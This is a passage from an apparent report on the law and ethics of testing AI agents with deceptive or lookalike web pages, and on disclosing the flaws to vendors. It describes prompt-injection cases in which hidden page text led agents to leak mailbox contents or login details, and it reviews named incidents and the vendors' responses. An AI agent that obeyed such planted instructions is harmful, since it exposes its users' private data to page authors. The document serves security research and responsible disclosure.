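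Courts usually ask whether people would be confused, so a page that fools an agent but would not fool a person does not fit this standard well. As agents begin to buy tickets for their users, a company may well argue that confusing the agent amounts to confusing the customer.

The domain name is a separate risk. A US law against cybersquatting applies to anyone who registers a domain name confusingly similar to a trademark and intends in bad faith to profit from that trademark. A court can award between $1,000 and $100,000 for each name. A researcher normally has no such intent to profit. False contact details count as a sign of bad faith, so a tester also protects herself by registering the domain in her own name.

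The railway might prefer a quicker route, the UDRP, an arbitration procedure that registrars of .com and many other domains require their customers to accept. The railway would have to show that the name is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the tester has no legitimate interest in it, and that she registered and used it in bad faith. The panel cannot award damages, but it can transfer the domain to the railway, which would end the study. The tester can avoid most of this risk by putting the page at a neutral address, such as a subdomain of her own research site. However, a neutral address gives the agent a clearer clue that it is on the wrong site, which makes the test easier to pass.

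Copyright protects the railway's text, photographs and any sufficiently original logo. In the United States, a tester could argue that copying them is fair use because her purpose is research and a private test page does not compete with the railway's site. Courts decide fair use case by case, so she can limit her risk by writing her own text in a similar style and copying only enough to make the agent mistake the page for the real one.

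Lookalike pages that ask for data may also break California's anti-phishing law, which forbids posing as a business on a web page to induce another person to provide identifying information. A tester who sends only her own agent, with an invented name and card number, does not induce another person to provide anything. But if the page is also open to other people's agents, one of them may enter real details, and the tester would have to argue that misleading the agent was not the same as inducing its owner.

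### Data about other people

A server log records visitors' IP addresses. The EU's highest court held in *Breyer v. Germany* (2016) that these can be personal data if the website's owner can lawfully find out who was using them. A European tester therefore needs a legal basis even for an ordinary log. She can usually rely on her legitimate interest in running the study, provided she keeps only the data she needs and deletes it on time. If she tests chatbots only through her own accounts, the addresses belong mostly to vendors, although xAI's fetcher often appears to visit from household connections.

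An open trap is much harder to justify. If a stranger's agent mentions an illness in the sourdough guestbook, the tester holds health data. European law bans the use of such data unless a specific exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, which the tester cannot get in advance, and certain kinds of research with safeguards. A trap that accepts only a fixed code avoids most of this difficulty.

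US law has no general equivalent, but wiretap laws restrict the interception of other people's communications. A tester can argue that her server was a party to the exchange and intercepted nothing. This argument is good for an ordinary request but weaker if her page made an agent hand over a private conversation between its user and the vendor. Federal law also does not protect a party who records a communication in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong.

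A lawsuit filed on 27 November 2026 shows how much money such claims can involve. Two Californians accuse Perplexity of collecting the full addresses of pages they visited in its Comet browser after they had switched off access to their browsing history. They seek $5,000 per violation under California's privacy law, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. The court has not ruled, and the facts differ from those of a research trap. But if a trap captured fifty strangers' conversations and the same law applied, claims of $5,000 for each conversation would total $250,000.

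### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers more than its American counterpart. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person does not have to enter the computer herself. A hidden instruction that makes a stranger's agent reveal its user's task closely fits this wording. A tester who uses her own account is trying to reach data she invented, but her legal position would be weaker if she tried to extract the vendor's standing instructions.

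Section 3 of the Act covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, whether the person intends the impairment or is reckless about it. A tester who publishes a page that makes agents reload until they crash could therefore commit this offence without wishing to harm anyone in particular.

The Act has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at a defence, subject to safeguards, for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Until Parliament enacts one, a British researcher depends on the vendor's permission and on prosecutors deciding that a case would not serve the public interest.

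Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by submitting a false representation to a device, even if no human is involved. An honest tester does not commit this offence, because it also requires dishonesty and an intent to make a gain or cause a loss.

In the EU, a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires every member state to criminalise unauthorised access, at least when the offender gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Its preamble states that breaking a website's terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution, which makes a criminal case unlikely when testers use their own accounts. A national court could decide either way on whether a model's trained resistance to planted instructions is a "security measure", since persuasive wording can overcome it.

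Some countries go further and protect researchers by law. Since 2023, Belgium has shielded people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission, if they intend no harm, do no more than necessary, and report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. Portugal adopted a similar exemption in December 2025, but it excludes phishing and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). A lookalike page that asks an agent for a password looks like phishing, even if it deceives only software working for the tester. A tester in Portugal should therefore get the vendor's permission rather than count on the exemption.

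The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what testers want. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse people's data, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this chapter, but Meta refused.

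The promise covers lawsuits and account closures, but its scope is narrow. The code is voluntary and concerns large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The companies also set the criteria for choosing evaluators. A tester who opens an ordinary account and sends Claude to a false page about a museum is not an evaluator under the code. She might qualify if she applied with a plan to study hijacked agents as a cyber risk.

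### The rules applied to each kind of test

In the table, "settled" means a law's wording or an established ruling gives a fairly clear answer, and "untested" means the answer relies on analogy. The lookalike column covers pages that only the tester's own agent visits.

| Law | Own-account test | Lookalike test | Open trap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US computer crime | Settled for false facts. Untested for instructions that defeat safeguards | As for an own-account test | Untested. Taking over a stranger's agent may count as access or damage |
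| US prosecution policy | Settled for tests of security flaws. Untested for wrong answers | As for an own-account test | Untested, and doubtful if strangers could suffer harm |
| Section 1201 | Untested in court. The Copyright Office sees no violation in common techniques alone | As for an own-account test | As for an own-account test |
| Trademarks and domain names | Settled. No issue if the subject is invented | Settled that the owner can try to take the domain. Untested whether fooling an agent counts as confusion | No issue unless the page is also a lookalike |
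| Copyright | Settled. No issue if the tester wrote the page | Fair use, which courts decide case by case | No issue unless the page copies someone's work |
| Privacy | Settled. Invented data is safe, but EU rules can cover the log | As for an own-account test | Settled that EU rules cover strangers' personal data. Untested under US wiretap laws |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Settled for the tester's own data. Untested for the vendor's hidden instructions | As for an own-account test | Untested, but the wording appears to cover taking strangers' data |
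| EU directive on attacks | Settled that a breach of terms alone should not lead to prosecution | As for an own-account test, though Portugal's exemption excludes phishing | Untested whether misleading a model gets past a "security measure" |

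## Who should be told about the findings, and how have vendors responded?

A tester who finds a flaw should first tell whoever can fix it, usually the vendor, and publish once the vendor has had a fair chance to act. Vendors' responses have ranged from a patch within nine days to no reply, and testers and vendors have often disagreed about whether it is a security flaw if a model can be misled. Most accounts come from the testers, so the vendors' side is poorly documented.

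### From evidence to publication

*Coordinated disclosure* means telling a vendor about a flaw privately and publishing after an agreed delay. Suppose the lighthouse museum's tester hides a line on her booking page, and an agent responds by copying the subject of its user's latest email into the booking form. The agent does this in 18 of 30 trials with the hidden line and never without it. The mailbox belongs to her test account, so the email is invented.

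She first gathers evidence that others could check: the page as her server sent it, the timestamped log entries, the agent's full replies, the model version, and the counts for both pages.

She then sends the evidence through the vendor's private channel. Some companies take reports through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, and many list an address in security.txt, a small file on their website. Her report should begin with the harm, which is that a web page can obtain text from a user's mailbox.

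In the next step, *triage*, staff at the vendor or the platform try to reproduce the flaw, decide whether the programme covers it, and judge how serious it is. If they accept the report, the researcher and the vendor agree on an *embargo*, a period in which she keeps the details private while the vendor prepares a fix. When the fix is ready, she repeats her trials and publishes.

She should propose a publication date in her first message, so that a vendor can't postpone publication indefinitely by not replying. This is harder with OpenAI, whose safe harbour protects her only if she waits for its agreement.

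### A flaw that appears only sometimes

Vendors can often confirm an ordinary software flaw with one attempt, but a deceptive page may work on a model only occasionally, and staff who can't reproduce the flaw may close the report. If an attack works one time in five, staff need 14 attempts for a 96% chance of seeing it work at least once. The tester should therefore suggest how many attempts to make when she reports her counts.

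The same uncertainty applies to checking a fix. Suppose the vendor announces a patch and the attack then fails in all ten of the museum tester's next trials. If it still worked 60% of the time, ten failures would have only about a 1 in 9,500 chance of happening, so its success rate has almost certainly fallen. But if it now worked 25% of the time, she would still see ten failures about 6% of the time. She can therefore report that the attack works much less often, but not that the vendor has eliminated it. She should also try rewording the hidden line, in case the vendor has blocked only the wording in her report.

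Even a fix to ordinary software can be incomplete. In April 2026, LayerX told Anthropic that any other extension in a user's browser could send commands to Claude's Chrome extension. Shrivastava reports in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix* that, according to LayerX, Anthropic had already found the problem and promised a fix. Anthropic released the patch nine days after LayerX's report. According to VentureBeat, the patch left the vulnerable code in place, and LayerX got around it in less than a day.

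When an attack combines several flaws, a vendor may fix them at different times. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* describes three flaws that the security firm Oasis found. The first let a link put invisible instructions into a user's chat, the second let Claude send the user's data to an attacker's account, and the third let an attacker disguise an outside link as Anthropic's. Anthropic had fixed only the first when the article appeared. That fix stopped the attack as Oasis had built it, but an attacker who planted instructions somewhere else might still have been able to use the second flaw.

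Several vendors may also share a weakness. If a tester tells only one and it announces a fix, attackers learn what to try on the others, so the tester should normally notify them all on the same day and give them the same publication date. LayerX staggered its notices about its puzzle test, in which six agents copied login details to win a game. It told Perplexity on 20 October 2025, four other vendors on 30 October, and Anthropic on 26 January 2026.

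### Safety issue or security flaw?

A report can fail at triage because the vendor puts it in the wrong category. On 25 October 2025 the security blog Embrace The Red reported to Anthropic, through HackerOne, a way to make Claude send a user's data to an attacker. The blog's *Claude Pirate* (2025) says the programme closed the report as out of scope an hour later. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that it accepted reports of such flaws and blamed the closure on a process error.

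A later report from the same blog was less successful. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* says that the programme closed a March 2026 report as a safety issue and suggested another Anthropic address. The author wrote to that address, received no reply, and published the attack.

Researchers can make this less likely by reporting the model's mistake separately from what the software let it do. The museum tester should first report that text left a mailbox without the user's approval, which a confirmation step could prevent, and then explain how the page misled the model.

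Anthropic has also rejected reports about its coding tools. The security firm Mitiga reported on 10 April 2026 that a malicious software package could redirect Claude Code's connections and steal login tokens, and Anthropic ruled it out of scope two days later. Another firm reported that project folders run code once a user chooses to trust them, and Anthropic declined that report as outside its threat model. VentureBeat interprets these replies to mean that Anthropic treats the user's decision to trust something as the security boundary.

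That position is defensible when a user has approved a folder, though VentureBeat points out that the approval box does not show what it authorises. It is much weaker for a deceptive web page, because someone who asks an agent to summarise a page has not agreed to let the page's author direct the agent.

The bounty programmes mostly exclude false answers, so the tester can report one through the product's feedback form instead. If the answer concerns a real person or company, the tester can tell them too. A long embargo would usually protect few people, because planting a false claim on a web page takes no special skill.

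### Two decisions in November 2026

Two studies from November 2026 took opposite approaches to disclosure. Zendel and colleagues treated their fake safety warnings as a vulnerability. Before releasing any materials, they notified the providers of all six models, the vendors of the four browser agents, and the makers of the two detectors. Each notice included the team's defence and started a ninety-day embargo, which the team extends if a fix is under way.

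The embargo covers only the complete set of fake reviews and the templates behind them. The paper explains how the attack works and prints one shortened example of each kind. This seems a fair compromise. Anyone can write a false review, so the idea gives an attacker little help, but a large tested collection would save them work. The team does not report how any of the companies replied.

Chen and colleagues set no embargo because they considered their findings to be about how fetchers treat publishers and users, not security vulnerabilities. This reasoning is convincing for most of the findings. OpenAI had already stated publicly that robots.txt might not apply to its fetcher, so an embargo on that finding would have kept nothing secret. Publication also helps the people affected. For example, a website owner who learns that chatbots can't read text supplied by JavaScript can put that text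 in plain HTML the same day.

Their findings about stored pages are closer to a security problem. Shared caches have sometimes given one user's private page to another, so the team tested for this with personalised links and found no leak. If they had found one, they would have needed to warn the vendors first. A smaller risk remains because a false page can stay in other people's answers for a day or more after its owner corrects it, and an attacker could exploit that delay.

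Researchers can notify a vendor without accepting an embargo, by sending it a draft a week before publication, once the measurements are complete. The vendor might correct a mistake or explain a change that outsiders can see but not account for, such as the one Anthropic made to its handling of "no-store" pages during the study.

### What happened after the reports

In January 2025 Benjamin Flesch, a German security researcher, found a flaw that let anyone make ChatGPT's crawler flood a website with requests. His advisory, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025), lists nine attempts to report the flaw. When he wrote to the address in OpenAI's security.txt file, he received a reply that the mailbox was no longer in use. OpenAI's privacy office referred him to a help page in a reply he thought was AI-written. Microsoft, whose servers sent the requests, closed the case,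 and HackerOne's staff refused to forward his report to Cloudflare.

Flesch published the advisory on 10 January, with working code. According to CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites*, he said the companies had ignored or dismissed his reports until the press covered the flaw. OpenAI then disabled the vulnerable feature. The article includes no comment from OpenAI or Microsoft.

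His account of the channels is detailed, and a dead address in a security.txt file is hard to excuse. But he found the flaw in January and published by the tenth, so the companies had at most ten days. Publishing the code that soon also gave attackers a tool against websites whose owners could not fix OpenAI's software.

Anthropic handled the fake coffee shop more effectively, at least for its users. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) described the attack on 9 July. Willison reports that Anthropic paid no bounty because it said it had already identified the flaw, and that it has since stopped Claude's fetch tool from following links on pages it has fetched. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) also says that Anthropic claimed it already knew about the flaw and that it blocked the links. But both accounts probably rely on Paul, so they do not independently confirm what Anthropic told him.

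Anthropic's claim that it already knew about the flaw may well be true. Claude's restrictions on which addresses it could open show that the company had thought about this kind of theft. But an outsider can't check the claim, and it saves the company a payment. Anthropic could settle the doubt by showing the reporter a dated internal record. If it did know, it still has to explain why it left the flaw open.

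The fix does not depend on Claude's judgement, so it was stronger than training Claude to distrust one story would have been. It also makes the tool somewhat less convenient, because it can't follow useful links on a fetched page either.

LayerX's puzzle test got the widest range of responses. LayerX lists OpenAI's case as fixed, Anthropic's patch as failed, and Perplexity's case as "Closed / ignored". Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, repeats these outcomes and adds no statements from the vendors.

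"Closed / ignored" could mean that Perplexity considered the report and rejected it, or that nobody looked at it properly. The company had taken a similar position before. According to AI Central's *open sesame*, LayerX disclosed an attack in October 2025 that used a malicious link to make Comet leak data, and Perplexity initially said it had no security impact. After a separate disclosure that November, the company disabled a risky Comet feature without announcing the change. A silent fix protects users, but outsiders have to work out what changed and whether the fix is complete.

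LayerX published about eight months after its first reports and five months after telling Anthropic. That gave the vendors plenty of time, but it was less fair to users of the three browsers whose makers never answered. With an earlier warning, those users could have protected themselves by restricting what the agent could reach, as LayerX now advises. When a vendor doesn't respond, a shorter embargo with a general warning to users is probably better than a long wait.

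Zenity reported its findings about attacks on Atlas to OpenAI in January 2026. According to Gulf News, OpenAI responded that prompt injection is an area of active research, that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year, and that the same protections now cover browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. This response does not establish whether the WhatsApp attack still worked after the updates. Because OpenAI was discontinuing Atlas, a new test would have to use the replacement products.

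Amazon, like OpenAI, needed to know about the findings because its shopping assistant, Rufus, also had a gap to close. Gulf News mentions no report to Amazon. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had less to fix because the attack used an account already open in the browser and did not exploit a flaw in WhatsApp.

The table compares the cases. "Not stated" means that the accounts cited here do not give the information.

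| Case | Reported | Vendor's reply | Fix | Bounty | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flesch, ChatGPT's crawler | By 10 January 2025 | No useful reply by 10 January | OpenAI later disabled the feature | Not stated | 10 January 2025 |
| LayerX, Comet | 20 October 2025 | "Closed / ignored" | None, according to Horne | Not stated | June 2026 |
| LayerX, Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Not stated | Fixed, according to LayerX | Not stated | June 2026 |
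| LayerX, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | 30 October 2025 | None | Not stated | Not stated | June 2026 |
| LayerX, Claude for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Not stated | Patch failed, according to LayerX | Not stated | June 2026 |
| Zenity, Atlas | January 2026 | Active research and stronger protections | General updates, with no result given for this attack | Not stated | August 2026 |
| Paul, Claude | Not stated | Already known | Anthropic stopped the tool following links on fetched pages | None | 9 July 2026 |
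| Zendel and colleagues, models, browsers and detectors | Before releasing materials | Not stated | The team supplied a defence | Not stated | November 2026 |

These cases can't show which vendor responds best. Researchers have more reason to write about a bad experience than about a report that led to a quick fix. The flaws also differ in how hard they are to fix, since disabling one feature is much easier than making a model harder to persuade. The rules also changed when OpenAI opened its bounty for hijacked agents in March 2026, after LayerX and Zenity had sent their reports.

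Vendors sometimes leave a flaw unfixed even when nobody disputes that they know about it. *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw* (Lyons, November 2026) reported that certain browser extensions could make Claude's desktop app run code on a user's computer. Anthropic had known about the flaw since May and had not fixed it. Months of inaction after a private report are a good reason to warn the public, though not necessarily to publish working exploit code.

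### How much detail to publish

Researchers can almost always publish the number of trials, the dates, the product versions, the control results and the vendor's reply. None of this helps an attacker much, yet firms often leave it out. LayerX marked Atlas as "Fixed" in its table without giving a version or the number of times it repeated the attack. Its account of the Chrome extension was more useful because it included the patched version and the reason the patch was incomplete.

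Publishing the exact wording of a planted instruction needs more care. Once a vendor has removed the software route an attack depends on, publishing the wording puts few of that vendor's users at risk. If the only defence is the model's judgement, the same wording may still work on other products, and a slightly altered version may work on the same product. It is then safer to describe the method publicly and share the wording only with vendors and with researchers who want to check the result.

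Flesch could have followed this approach with the flaw he found in ChatGPT's crawler. His advisory included log entries showing a burst of requests from the crawler to his own server. He could have published those entries with a general description of the flaw to warn website owners, and sent the working code privately to OpenAI and Microsoft.

Publicity also has commercial value. LayerX's *AI Browser Protection* advertises a product that blocks malicious pages from abusing AI agents, the danger LayerX's puzzle demonstrates. The guest who discussed the research on Techstrong TV's *Inside BioShocking* was a LayerX product marketer who was helping to integrate the firm into Akamai, a large internet company. But LayerX also advises vendors to ask users before an agent reads data in a logged-in account, which vendors can do without buying anything from LayerX.

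Academic papers can have similar ties. The fake-warning study has one author who leads a research team at Zenity and another who has worked there. Zendel and colleagues declare both connections and state that Zenity neither funded nor directed the work. The connections are still relevant because Zenity sells security for AI agents and the study found weaknesses in two other companies' detectors. The team's decision to give its defence away reduces the concern.

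Vendors also have an interest in dismissing reports, because classifying one as out of scope or already known lets them avoid paying a bounty and may spare them bad publicity. The best way to check the claims of both researchers and vendors is for independent testers to repeat the tests.

### A shared system for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a remedy for many of these problems. Researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Vendors would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for good-faith research, and a coordination centre would pass reports to everyone affected. The paper's definition of a flaw includes safety failures and other undesirable effects, so researchers could report problems that are not conventional security holes.

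A standard form with fields for the success rate, number of attempts and model version would make intermittent failures easier to reproduce. A broader programme could have kept Embrace The Red's second report from being closed at one address and left unanswered at another. The coordination centre would help most with weaknesses shared across vendors. LayerX had to contact six vendors, and Zendel and colleagues had to reach model providers, browser makers and detector companies.

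A centre would hold details of many attacks that still work, so a leak from it could do more damage than a leak from one researcher. Broad programmes could also attract thousands of reports of ordinary wrong answers. The centre would need to screen reports by likely harm without repeating the mistake of rejecting everything that does not look like conventional hacking.

Current practice matches the proposal only in part. OpenAI's 2026 bounty for hijacked agents widened the range of flaws the company pays for, and HackerOne's safe-harbour statement of January 2026 covers unintended outcomes as well as security flaws. Both fit the proposal, but it may not have prompted them. The AI Incident Database gives the public a shared record, including Flesch's advisory, but adding a report to it does not send the report to the vendor or track a fix. In the cases covered here, researchers still had to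 find the right contacts themselves.
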